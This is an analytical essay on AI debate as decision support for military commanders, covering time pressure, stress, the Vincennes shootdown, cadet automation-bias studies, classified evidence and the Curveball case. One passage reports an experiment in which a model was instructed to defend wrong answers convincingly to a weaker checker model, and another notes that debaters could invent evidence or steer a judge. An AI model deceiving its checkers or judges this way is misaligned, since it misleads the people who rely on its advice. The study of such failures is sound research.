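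For the fourth row, the researchers counted a decision as right if it put the share of tumour cells on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for one type of DNA test. Wrong advice overturned right decisions as often with the countdown as without it, but with so few cases, the true effect could be a fall or a rise of about four percentage points. The mistakes were larger under the countdown, but a standard test on the 19 cases in each group gives p of about 0.2, so this difference could also be chance.

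The same count shows that an adviser can improve estimates and still damage decisions. In 67 cases people moved to the AI's side of the 25% line, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people sometimes give a different estimate when asked again after two weeks, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI. Still, commanders often face decisions that depend on which side of a threshold an estimate falls. A more accurate estimate of a bridge's strength does not help if it is still on the wrong side of a tank's weight.

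In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested whether the timing of AI advice matters. Participants played doctors choosing medicines for sick aliens according to a set of logical rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before deciding, some saw them only after making a first choice, some had no AI, and others got a mixture. One timer showed the time left overall, and another for each puzzle added pressure to finish it.

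In the larger experiment, with 316 participants, people under time pressure followed wrong advice more often when they saw the advice before deciding than in the other conditions. They also answered faster. Participants without time pressure showed no such difference. Swaroop and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, and people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner.

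A smaller experiment, with 159 participants, switched time pressure on and off every five minutes. People changed how they used the AI when they first came under pressure, and largely kept the new behaviour after the pressure was removed. If officers respond similarly, a staff that always practises under time pressure might keep its hurried habits even when it has all day to decide.

People who relied too much on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. In the larger experiment, only participants who did not over-rely on the AI were more accurate with mixed assistance than both people without AI and the AI alone. A headquarters might therefore learn more from testing its own commander than from the average results of other people.

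Other experiments differ on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one that found more reliance and another that found less. Swaroop's group describes a study in which people received advice after making a first choice, and their reliance on it rose or fell depending on the task and on when the time pressure began. Kahn and her co-authors gave West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, but they changed the difficulty along with the time, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of time.

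None of these participants heard a second adviser argue the opposite case. Debate might protect a hurried judge from anchoring, because two recommendations arrive together and neither comes first. Michael's group had its debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, partly so that the first speaker could not frame the whole debate. A commander's staff would lose that protection if they received the planner's recommendation at noon and the critic's reply ten minutes later. Debate could also make judgement worse, because a judge with two cases to read has less time for each and may choose whichever sounds more confident.

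The two 2022 experiments with QuALITY stories come closest to a comparison of time limits. Judges who read the arguments did about as well in the first experiment, with 90 seconds, as in the second, with five minutes. But the experiments also differed in how they selected judges and set up the task, and all the judges could open the story. To measure the effect of a deadline, researchers would need to give the same debates to similar people, with two minutes for some and ten for others.

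## Would stress and military training make officers worse or better judges?

Stress would probably make officers less likely to consider both sides fully, while military training may make them harder to mislead. The evidence for both is indirect, because the experiments on stress did not involve debates, and in the best experiment on future officers, the adviser gave an answer without arguing for it.

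### Stress without a deadline

Danger and haste usually come together, so it is hard to tell which of them causes a mistake. An experiment published in 1987 separated them by testing the effect of stress without a time limit. In it, 101 students solved decision problems on a computer. Some faced a threat they could control, others faced one they could not, and the rest faced none. Students under either kind of threat were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. Having control over the threat made no difference. How students searched was also related to whether they answered correctly.

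Some of Michael's judges made a similar mistake when they were in no danger, by stopping after one round or right after changing sides. A commander under fire may be more tempted to do this, even with an hour to spare, so extra time alone might not help. Debate does reduce the problem in one respect, because there are only two answers and the judge sees both in the opening statements. A stressed judge is therefore more likely to miss a rebuttal than to overlook an option.

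Stress may also affect which arguments a judge notices. A press release from the Association for Psychological Science (2012) describes a review by Mara Mather and Nichole Lighthall. In the experiments they reviewed, after holding a hand in ice water for a few minutes or giving a speech, people paid more attention to positive information and discounted negative information. They also learned better from good results than from bad ones.

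In the river-crossing example, the planner promises a crossing before dawn, and the critic's main point is that the bridge may fail. If stress made the commander discount bad news, the critic would be at a disadvantage even with good evidence. This is a guess, because learning from results differs from weighing an opponent's argument. A headquarters could guard against this with little effort by having the critic explain the rival plan's benefits as well as the first plan's risks.

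Stress does not always make decisions worse. Akinola's *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?* describes an experiment in which police officers went through a stressful experience and then decided, in a computer simulation, whether to shoot armed and unarmed men. Officers with larger rises in the stress hormone cortisol made fewer mistakes. The improvement was largest when the target was an armed black man, whom stereotypes present as the most threatening. But the officers who reacted strongly may have differed from the others in other ways, so the result does not prove that stress helped. Spotting a weapon is also much quicker and simpler than following an argument.

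Another factor is whether people feel able to cope. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a "challenge" state, in which people find a situation demanding but believe they can handle it, from a "threat" state, in which the demands seem too great. Military training may give officers good reason to feel challenged, in which case experiments on students would overstate how much stress harms officers. But no laboratory threat compares with responsibility for the lives of a brigade, and these experiments did not test people who had gone a night without sleep.

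### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board. The ship had been fighting Iranian patrol boats. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread data from the ship's Aegis defence system and concluded that the plane was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter jet.

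The ship destroyed the plane seven minutes after detecting it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That is slightly less than the time needed to read one of Khan's 900-word debates. The Navy's investigators thought that stress, "task fixation" and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, but the crew was also short of time, so the case cannot show how they would have done under stress alone.

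Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, meaning the rejection of a machine's correct advice. They write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it. The newspaper describes a different failure, in which the crew misread correct figures. Giving people a reason to trust a machine addresses distrust, but those who have misread a screen need someone to make them look again.

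A second adviser assigned to argue that the plane was harmless could have done the latter. It could have pointed out in a few seconds that the plane was climbing and was in a civilian corridor, both strong points. Nobody can know whether the captain of the Vincennes would have listened. He also had a recent reason to fear the opposite mistake. In 1987, the captain of another American ship, the USS Stark, had held his fire because he did not think an approaching aircraft was a threat, and its attack killed dozens of his crew. An adviser arguing for restraint would have been wrong on the Stark, so a commander cannot simply side with the more cautious adviser.

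### A screen showing the evidence for and against

The US Navy responded to the shootdown with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that experienced crews made similar mistakes in simulations. Some remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, or attached information to the wrong aircraft. Others stuck to their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later. Time pressure and ambiguous information made such biases worse.

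The researchers then designed displays to help a ship's captain and the officer who assists with tactical decisions. One panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, what was still unknown, and what the officers would have to assume. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, they might have to assume it was armed, which the captain could check by sending a friendly plane. The panel presented evidence on both sides, as a debate would, but nobody argued for either side.

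Eight expert teams each completed two simulated missions with the new displays and two without. The missions involved many aircraft and ships in a short time, some with unclear intentions. With the displays, teams identified more of the important contacts in the early and middle parts of a mission and were more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They issued about as many warnings with the displays as without.

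The experiment tested all the panels together, so it does not show how much the evidence panel contributed. Officers said that its evidence on both sides helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to use it. But observers who noted once a minute what the officers were looking at found that, under pressure, they mostly used the panels showing an aircraft's movements and the planned responses to it. The officers also found panels made for a quick look easier to use than those consisting mostly of text, and a debate transcript is entirely text.

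### Commanders who recognise a plan

Experienced commanders may not compare options at all. For a US Army report, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed people who command firefighters about unusual incidents that had demanded expertise. They found signs that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of the 156 decisions they studied. In more than 80%, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and chose the action that usually suited it. They called this recognition-primed decision-making.

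The Navy found the same habit in its own officers. According to an analysis that Morrison and colleagues cite, officers chose 94% of their actions by recognising which tactic applied under the rules of engagement. They usually understood a situation by matching it to something they had seen before, and worked out a new explanation in only 12% of cases.

Commanders who judge a debate between two plans must therefore compare options, which they seldom do on their own. An officer who recognises the northern bridge as a good crossing may be sure of it before the second adviser speaks. That officer would be like Rahman's most confident judges, who gained almost nothing from debate.

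Recognition can also be an advantage. Judges in the hidden-story experiments knew nothing about the story, while a commander who has planned many river crossings may know something that neither adviser has mentioned. How far to trust that knowledge depends on how the commander gained it. Firefighters attend many fires and soon see whether their decisions worked. Few officers have had as much practice against a capable enemy, who may also be trying to make a dangerous situation look familiar.

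The interviews do not settle whether comparing options would have led to better decisions. They relied on memory, and a commander may forget an alternative that came to mind only for a moment. They also recorded how commanders chose without testing whether another choice would have turned out better.

If commanders do think this way, it may be more useful to debate whether one plan will work than which of two plans is better. The planner would defend the northern crossing, and the critic would name the fact most likely to make it fail. Elasky's and Kenton's groups used critics of this kind, but only with AI judges.

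Training might also make officers more willing to question their first impression. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes a method for teaching naval officers to do this when time is short. In a test with US Army officers, reported in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues found that training in critical thinking did not lower officers' confidence in their assessments or make them oversensitive to new information. This gives some reassurance to commanders who may worry that constantly questioning a plan will make them hesitate.

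### West Point cadets and wrong advice

The best evidence on military training comes from Kahn and colleagues, who compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds.

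In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI system or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They decided at random whether its advice was right.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
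| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Changed answer when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The second and third rows measure the same mistake, following the AI when it was wrong, with different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% make the mistake look rarer because their denominators include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and civilians nearly one time in five. The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

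The fourth row is poor evidence that officers reject good advice from machines, or that cadets do so as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But their measure records only that a person did not switch answers, and the percentages suggest that it includes people who were already right. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, nearly nine in ten cadets who received correct advice kept their answer, and most of them probably had nothing to correct.

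### Better judgement, or reluctance to change an answer?

Cadets may have followed bad advice less often simply because they followed any advice less often. They changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds, compared with 11.6% for civilians. If cadets had been no better at recognising bad advice, but less willing to switch by that same proportion, they would have followed wrong advice about 10% of the time. This is within the study's margin of error for cadets (4.4% to 12.1%). The estimate is slightly unfair to them, because people who more often start with the right answer have more chances to be misled.

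The last two rows of the table are better evidence of judgement. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one that had not, while testing made little difference to civilians. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to cadets, who seem to have cared more about whether it had been tested.

If the planner in a debate is the headquarters' official system and the critic is a newer one, officers may favour the planner because of its record, even when the critic has found a real mistake. Automation bias would then take the form of following the machine with the better reputation, since a judge cannot simply follow the machine when two of them disagree.

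Kahn and her co-authors suggest that education and experience with AI help explain the cadets' results. Cadets did know more about AI, but people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for group. Something else about the cadets may have mattered, such as how West Point selects them or how seriously they took the task. They volunteered through a required course for a small amount of extra credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

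The civilians came from a larger experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least AI background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

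The data do not clearly support the claim by Kahn's group that cadets are further along this curve than civilians, past the point where a little knowledge makes people too trusting. In the statistical model from the larger experiment, people rely on AI most when they score about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 index of AI background. The cadets averaged 0.41, which puts the typical cadet near the peak. But the simple averages in the same experiment peak much lower, at around 0.2, and the two studies weighted the index differently, so the cadets' place on the curve is uncertain.

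Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The civilians scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In the larger experiment, people who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong. The difference between cadets and civilians remained when Kahn's group adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are only a rough measure of ability.

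The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from a range of countries, including Sweden and China. The cadets were also about 22 on average, and may not resemble a brigade commander with 20 years of experience.

For judging debates, the most important limit is that the participants received no arguments. The adviser only called the aircraft friendly or hostile. People who can resist a one-line answer may still be misled by a sustained argument, as many of Rahman's judges were.

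Debate might help officers less than it helps civilians if officers already keep their right answers. In Rahman's and Carro's studies, debate helped by getting judges to keep their right answers.

### What serving officers think of AI

Senior officers might treat AI advisers differently than cadets do. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the military will draw its future generals and admirals from officers like them. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated how much they would trust it. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including the technology's accuracy, its purpose, how much control people kept and how many civilians died.

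On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust in AI was 0.70 for the most accurate technology and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine acted alone. Civilian deaths mattered more than accuracy or human control, and trust fell by 0.31 between the lowest and highest numbers of deaths. The officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it.

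In an earlier summary in *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members question the merits of teaming with machines. Some did, including an officer who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the averages were mostly above the middle of the scale, so these officers leaned towards trust, provided that the system was accurate and a person stayed in charge.

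Debate meets the second condition, since it leaves the verdict to the officer. The first is harder to meet, because the survey told officers how accurate each technology was, while the judge of a debate has to work out which adviser is right. Lushenko also measured what officers said about trust, not whether they followed good advice and rejected bad advice. He acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the pressures of a crisis, such as lack of sleep and anxiety.

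The officers reacted strongly to civilian deaths, which suggests that responsibility for lives could change how they judge a debate. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. Such caution would help an officer if the AI planner was wrong, but hurt if it was right. In a debate, it might lead a commander to favour whichever adviser warned of more deaths, even if the warning was unfounded.

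### How large would a direct test need to be?

A direct test would have officers judge some questions after a debate and others after hearing a single adviser. The number of judgements it needs depends on the size of the difference it is looking for. If p₁ and p₂ are the accuracy rates under the two procedures, the number needed for each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

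The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that does not exist to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For the 84% and 74% that Michael's group found with human advisers, n is about 260 judgements for each procedure. A sample as large as West Point's, with each cadet judging one session, would provide only 118 and have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the difference. If debate's advantage among officers were only five points, say 84% against 79%, the study would need about 940 judgements for each procedure.

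Testing whether a deadline or stress weakens debate's advantage over consultancy would take far more judgements. Researchers would need four groups, so that they could test debate and consultancy each with and without the pressure. If the pressure cut the advantage from ten points to five, the study would have to detect that five-point drop despite chance variation in all four groups. That would take about 2,100 judgements in each group, or 8,400 altogether.

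Even these figures assume that every judgement is independent, but judgements by the same officer tend to resemble one another because some people are better judges than others. If each officer makes m judgements, and the correlation between them is ρ, researchers have to multiply the number of judgements needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgements per officer and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45. The comparison of debate with consultancy would then need about 76 officers, and the four-group study about 1,200. At ten minutes a judgement, the larger study would take about 2,000 hours of officers' time.

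Researchers could reduce these numbers by having every officer judge under all the conditions, so that differences in ability largely cancel out. They could also start with a harsher test, such as a two-minute limit or a night without sleep. If either removed the ten-point advantage completely, about 550 independent judgements in each group would be enough to show it.

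## What if the evidence is classified and the judge cannot check it?

Debate would probably lose much of its value, because the judges who did well without reading the story could still read verified quotations from it. A commander who is allowed to see the quoted evidence but has no time to open the source is in much the same position as those judges. A commander who sees only a mark confirming that the evidence exists has to trust whoever issued the mark. In both cases, the quotation may be genuine even though the report it comes from is false. An informant's false account of germ-weapons plants became part of the American case for invading Iraq in this way.

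### What the quotations did for the judges

Most of the judges Khan and colleagues surveyed relied mainly on quotes, which software had checked against the story. The researchers also tested an AI judge with only the quotes, only the arguments, or both. It did best with only the quotes and worst with only the arguments, in both debate and consultancy. Khan's group explains that an adviser defending the wrong answer can lie more easily when it does not have to quote, and that any free text helps it. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find debates that include them more natural to read.

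A debate in which both sides only summarise secret reports would resemble the version without quotes. But nobody has repeated the test with human judges, and the AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes they had been told to ignore.

Khan and colleagues limit their results to debates with verified evidence. Without it, they say, a debater on the wrong side could invent a version of the story that made its answer correct, and the judge could not tell. They expect useful debates to quote trusted sources or data, and leave open whether the method works when the evidence is much longer than one short story.

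Arguments may help the judge too. To explain why judges did better with human debaters than with consultants who quoted more, Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent who has read the same text fails to refute it. If the planner can read a secret report and the critic cannot, the commander learns nothing from the critic's silence, so a headquarters would have to give both systems the same access.

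### Cleared, but with no time to read

Suppose the planner quotes an engineer's report that repairs to the northern bridge are complete. The commander is allowed to read the report but has ten minutes to decide. This case is the closest to the experiments, except that a staff officer can open the report and read the lines around the quotation. An exact quotation can still mislead. The report's next sentence might be that nobody has tested the bridge with a heavy load. The critic should quote that sentence but may miss it, as honest debaters in the experiments sometimes did.

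The amount of evidence is a bigger difference. In an average human debate in Michael's experiment, the judge saw about 970 characters of a 27,700-character story. If a plan rested on 300 reports of that length, a commander shown the same amount of quotation would see about one character in 8,600. Michael and colleagues find it promising that judges needed so little of the text, since nobody could read all of a very large body of evidence. But a debater would also have much more trouble finding the deciding passage among 300 reports than in one story.

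### Not cleared, with only a mark to go on

Suppose the evidence comes from an agent inside the enemy's army, and the commander is not cleared to read the agent's reports. The planner writes that a sensitive source confirms the repairs, and a mark on the screen shows that the claim has passed a check.

The software in the experiments could only match exact words, so it could not verify a paraphrase like this one. Somebody has to read the report and decide whether it supports the claim. The commander then depends on that person's judgement and cannot tell whether they read it carefully.

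A headquarters might use another AI system to check claims against the classified reports. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tested how easily one model can fool another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was told to defend wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions while a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6% of cases, and in 9% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and had to keep up a convincing defence. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of its right ones, so Haiku's approval there was no sign that an answer was correct. Comparing a claim with a report is easier than answering a hard science question, but a headquarters would still need to measure the checker's error rate before relying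 on it.

A more ambitious solution is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The same paper gives the conditions under which its method of questioning an AI adviser would preserve this property, but it does not show how to build such a proof for a conversation with a language model. Even a working proof would show only that the secret report supports the planner's claim, and the report could still be wrong.

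### When the commander knows more than the debaters

The commander may also have classified information that the AI systems are not allowed to see. For example, a spy might have told the commander that the enemy expects a crossing in the north.

If the secret bears on the choice separately from the arguments in the debate, the commander can combine the two by multiplying odds. Say the debate leaves the commander 80% sure that the northern crossing is better, which is odds of 4 to 1. The commander thinks the agent's news is four times as likely if the southern crossing is better than if the northern one is. Multiplying the odds by one quarter gives 1 to 1, so the commander should now be undecided.

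The calculation fails if the debate depended on a claim that the secret contradicts. If the planner won by arguing that a northern crossing would surprise the enemy, the 80% is worthless, and the debaters need to argue the question again. The commander could ask which crossing they would argue for if the enemy expected an attack in the north. That question hints at the secret to anyone who reads the transcript, so the commander would be wise to ask about several other possibilities too.

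Khan's judges were no more accurate when they could ask questions, but they had no knowledge of their own to contribute. Michael and colleagues expect that a debate system answering real users' questions would need to know about the user's situation, and might have to ask about it before the debaters commit to their answers. They warn that debaters could use this exchange to steer the judge towards a harmful framing of the question. A commander with classified information therefore has reason to tell the debaters as little as possible, both to protect the secret and to avoid being steered, but the debaters may need some of that information to address the commander's situation.

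### Curveball

In November 1999, an Iraqi man asked for asylum in Munich. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) traces how his story reached the United Nations. He spoke in English and Arabic, and the Germans wrote up the interviews in German. The US Defense Intelligence Agency translated these write-ups into English and passed them to the CIA. The Germans refused to give the CIA the original transcripts or let its officers meet him. The only American official who met him before the invasion of Iraq had doubts.

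Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He wanted to use only authentic material, and his staff had spent days at CIA headquarters reviewing every item. He told the council that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness account.

A quote tool would not have stopped this. A debater could have quoted any of Curveball's hundred or so reports word for word, and the tool would have marked every passage as verified. Two of the other sources had supplied one report each on the mobile plants, and American intelligence had already judged a third source to be a fabricator.

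Exact quotation might have exposed some exaggeration. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, five senior German intelligence officials said that Curveball never claimed to have produced germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. Comparing American statements with the original interviews could have settled that, but the Americans did not have the interviews. (The Germans had an interest in shifting the blame, and according to American records, Curveball did claim to have been present at a germ-weapons accident.)

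Only evidence from outside the reports could show that the story itself was false. Images of one site showed a wall across the path that the mobile trailers supposedly used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. When an enemy really does practise deception, a debater can explain away awkward evidence, even if it has been verified, by calling it a trick.

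The CIA held something close to a debate in December 2002, when an assistant to the agency's deputy director called a meeting to settle how far to trust Curveball. An officer from the division that dealt with the Germans argued that nobody had properly vetted him. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. Prados calls the result an impasse, but the assistant played down the doubts in a summary of the meeting, and Curveball's claims stayed in use.

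The meeting lacked several features of a good debate. The assistant saw the analyst as the expert on the case and looked to her for answers, so the two sides were unequal from the start. The analyst questioned whether her opponent knew the reports well enough to judge them. Neither could question Curveball or read the original interviews. The meeting shows how a judge who cannot check a source may end up choosing between advisers by reputation, though one meeting cannot show that debate fails on secret evidence.

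### Grades for sources

Intelligence services have long attached ratings to their reports. NATO uses a code that British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. A letter rates the source, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, with F if nobody can tell. A number rates the information, from 1 if other sources confirm it to 5 if it is improbable, with 6 if nobody can tell. A commander who saw B3 beside a quotation would know that it came from a usually reliable source and was possibly true, which is more useful than knowing that the words are exact.

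The code works less well in practice. Graders are supposed to judge the source and the information separately, but they mostly choose matching pairs such as B2 or C3, so the number adds little to the letter.

People also read the same grade differently from one task to the next. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gave US Army captains pairs of reports with different grades, such as A3 and C1, each about an attack on a different camp. The captains chose which camp was more likely to be attacked. In a separate task, they gave a probability for each grade. In a third of cases, their probabilities contradicted their choices or were equal for both grades, and nearly all the captains contradicted themselves at least some of the time.

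The wording of a question also affects how people use the grades. In a later experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts compared an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) with a confirmed report from an unreliable one (E1). They rated the E1 report as more likely to be accurate but the A5 report as more trustworthy. Among 175 members of the public, only the difference in trustworthiness appeared. A debater with an A5 report could exploit this by calling it trustworthy, so a judge should ask how likely the report is to be accurate.

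The timing of a critic's attack on a source may also matter. Two other experiments suggest that when analysts have a lot of information to consider, they revise their judgement less in response to news about a source's reliability. If so, the critic should challenge a doubtful source early, before the planner has quoted it many times.

American rules now require a description as well. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* lists the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which applies across the US intelligence agencies. The 2015 version requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish intelligence from their own assumptions. The agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 did not meet these standards. It described Curveball as credible, apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary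 reader would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

A headquarters could require both AI debaters to state, beside each quotation, how the source could know the fact, whether anyone else had independently confirmed it, and which part of the argument was the debater's own inference. Even if a source's identity is secret, the commander could still learn whether all the quotations came from one person.

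### Two ways a check can fail

Debate is supposed to reduce a large question to something small that the judge can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows how to calculate how much such a check is worth when people make mistakes. It deals with a person questioning a single AI adviser, but the calculation also applies to a check produced by a debate.

Two error rates matter. A false claim may pass a check that the person carries out properly, with probability q. The person may also carry out the check wrongly. If c is the probability of doing it properly, and a botched check always lets a false claim through, the chance that a false claim passes is

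1 − c(1 − q).

If q is 20% and c is 90%, a false claim passes one check 28% of the time and three in a row about 2% of the time. But each check could also reject a true claim by mistake. An officer who is right 90% of the time completes all three checks properly only 73% of the time, so in the worst case about 27% of true claims would fail.

The formula shows why a hundred reports from Curveball were such weak evidence. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each check is equally likely to catch a false claim regardless of the earlier results. When one informant is lying and his first report gets through, the others will probably get through for the same reason. The paper also notes that checking a retrieved source does not show that the source is correct. For the claim that Iraq has mobile plants, a quote tool's c is nearly 100%, and its q may be too.

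Random checks are also weak because they can easily miss a single fault. The paper gives the example of a conference timetable that must meet 100 requirements. The organiser has time for 20 checks, each on a requirement picked at random, and each check has a 90% chance of being right. The organiser would need 332 passed checks to cut the risk of accepting a faulty timetable to 5%.

A critic can help by showing the judge where to look. Suppose a plan rests on 300 estimates, one of which is wrong enough to make the plan fail, and an officer does each check correctly 90% of the time.

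| What the officer checks | Chance of catching the fatal mistake | Chance of doing every check properly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 different estimates picked at random | 6% | 12% |
| One estimate named by a critic who finds the fatal mistake 70% of the time | 63% | 90% |

The 70% figure for the critic is invented, and a headquarters would have to measure the real one in exercises. It may fall almost to zero if the critic cannot read the report that contains the mistake. If the commander is not cleared to read the report, someone else has to do the check, and c then applies to that person.

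Several small checks can also beat one thorough one. In another of the paper's examples, a person tests an AI system's answer either by multiplying two large tables of numbers or by running five quick random tests, each of which misses a wrong answer at most half the time. Under the assumed error rates, the risk of accepting a wrong answer is at most 6.2% with the full multiplication and 3.3% with the five tests, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a right answer also falls, from 93.8% to 91.1%. The advantage disappears if the full multiplication is somewhat less demanding than the researchers assumed, and they did not test any of this on people. Still, a cleared officer with five minutes may do better answering a few narrow questions about a report than judging the whole of it.

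### Fewer judges and later feedback

Secrecy limits who can judge. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, each judge in the better half was right in at least 90% of the human debates, above the group's average. A headquarters with only three officers cleared for a source has to use those three, however well they judge, and has few votes to combine.

Secrecy also keeps people who doubt a source apart from people who depend on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's spying operations before the Iraq war, knew Curveball was difficult to handle but not that the biological weapons assessments rested mainly on Curveball. A division chief who heard that Curveball might be a fabricator thought little of it at the time because he assumed there were other sources. In a debate, the critic should therefore ask how much of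 the plan would survive if a given source were lying.

Outsiders can do little to correct such mistakes. Michael's group released its debates, and other researchers have since used them to train AI judges, but a headquarters that debates secret reports could not let independent researchers look for patterns in its judges' mistakes. Almost the whole file on Curveball was still secret in November 2007, more than four years after the invasion, when Prados published the available records.

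Feedback may also come too late to be useful. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that people using a real debate system may not get the immediate feedback that their judges got. The CIA issued its formal warning about Curveball in June 2004, sixteen months after Powell's speech. By then, an officer who had trusted Curveball might have moved to another post and never heard about the warning.

Judges may not need constant feedback to weigh arguments well. Khan's judges received none after their initial training, yet they did well in debates and were, if anything, underconfident. But a headquarters needs feedback to learn which sources, critics and checkers to trust, because it cannot estimate q or c without knowing which claims turned out to be false.

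It could get some of that feedback from exercises, in which the organisers know what is true and can plant false reports, and from old cases that are no longer secret. The old cases need careful selection because many of the best documented are famous failures like Curveball, and officers who practised only on those might learn to reject every secret source, even accurate ones.

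## Can a debate decide between plans when there is no answer key?

A debate can help a commander reject a plan that rests on a factual mistake, but it cannot show that the winning plan is good. In most experiments so far, the judge chose between two answers, one of which was correct. A military plan depends on a forecast of how the enemy will react and a judgement about what is worth risking, and every plan being considered may be bad. Nobody appears to have tested AI debate on such plans. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with AI judges in which no text was hidden from the judge, and from human organisations that have tried structured disagreement.

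### The better of two poor plans

Suppose the staff in the river-crossing example offer two plans, a northern crossing with a 50% chance of success and a southern one with a 40% chance. Two AI systems debate them, and the commander picks the northern one. Nobody has mentioned a railway bridge further upstream, where a crossing would have a 70% chance. The debate has led the commander to the better of the two plans, but that plan is still 20 percentage points less likely to succeed than the best one available.

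In this example, the debate adds little. A commander who tossed a coin between the two plans would have a 45% chance of success. One who judged as accurately as the judges of Michael's human debates, who were right 84% of the time, would have a 48.4% chance. The staff could instead spend the same ten minutes looking for a third plan, and the commander could toss a coin if they found nothing. The search would be the better use of time if it had at least a 14% chance of finding the railway bridge.

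A debate is most useful when one of the two plans is terrible, and least useful when both are mediocre. If the southern crossing had only a 10% chance of success, the debate would add nearly 14 points, and the search would need a 34% chance of success to match it.

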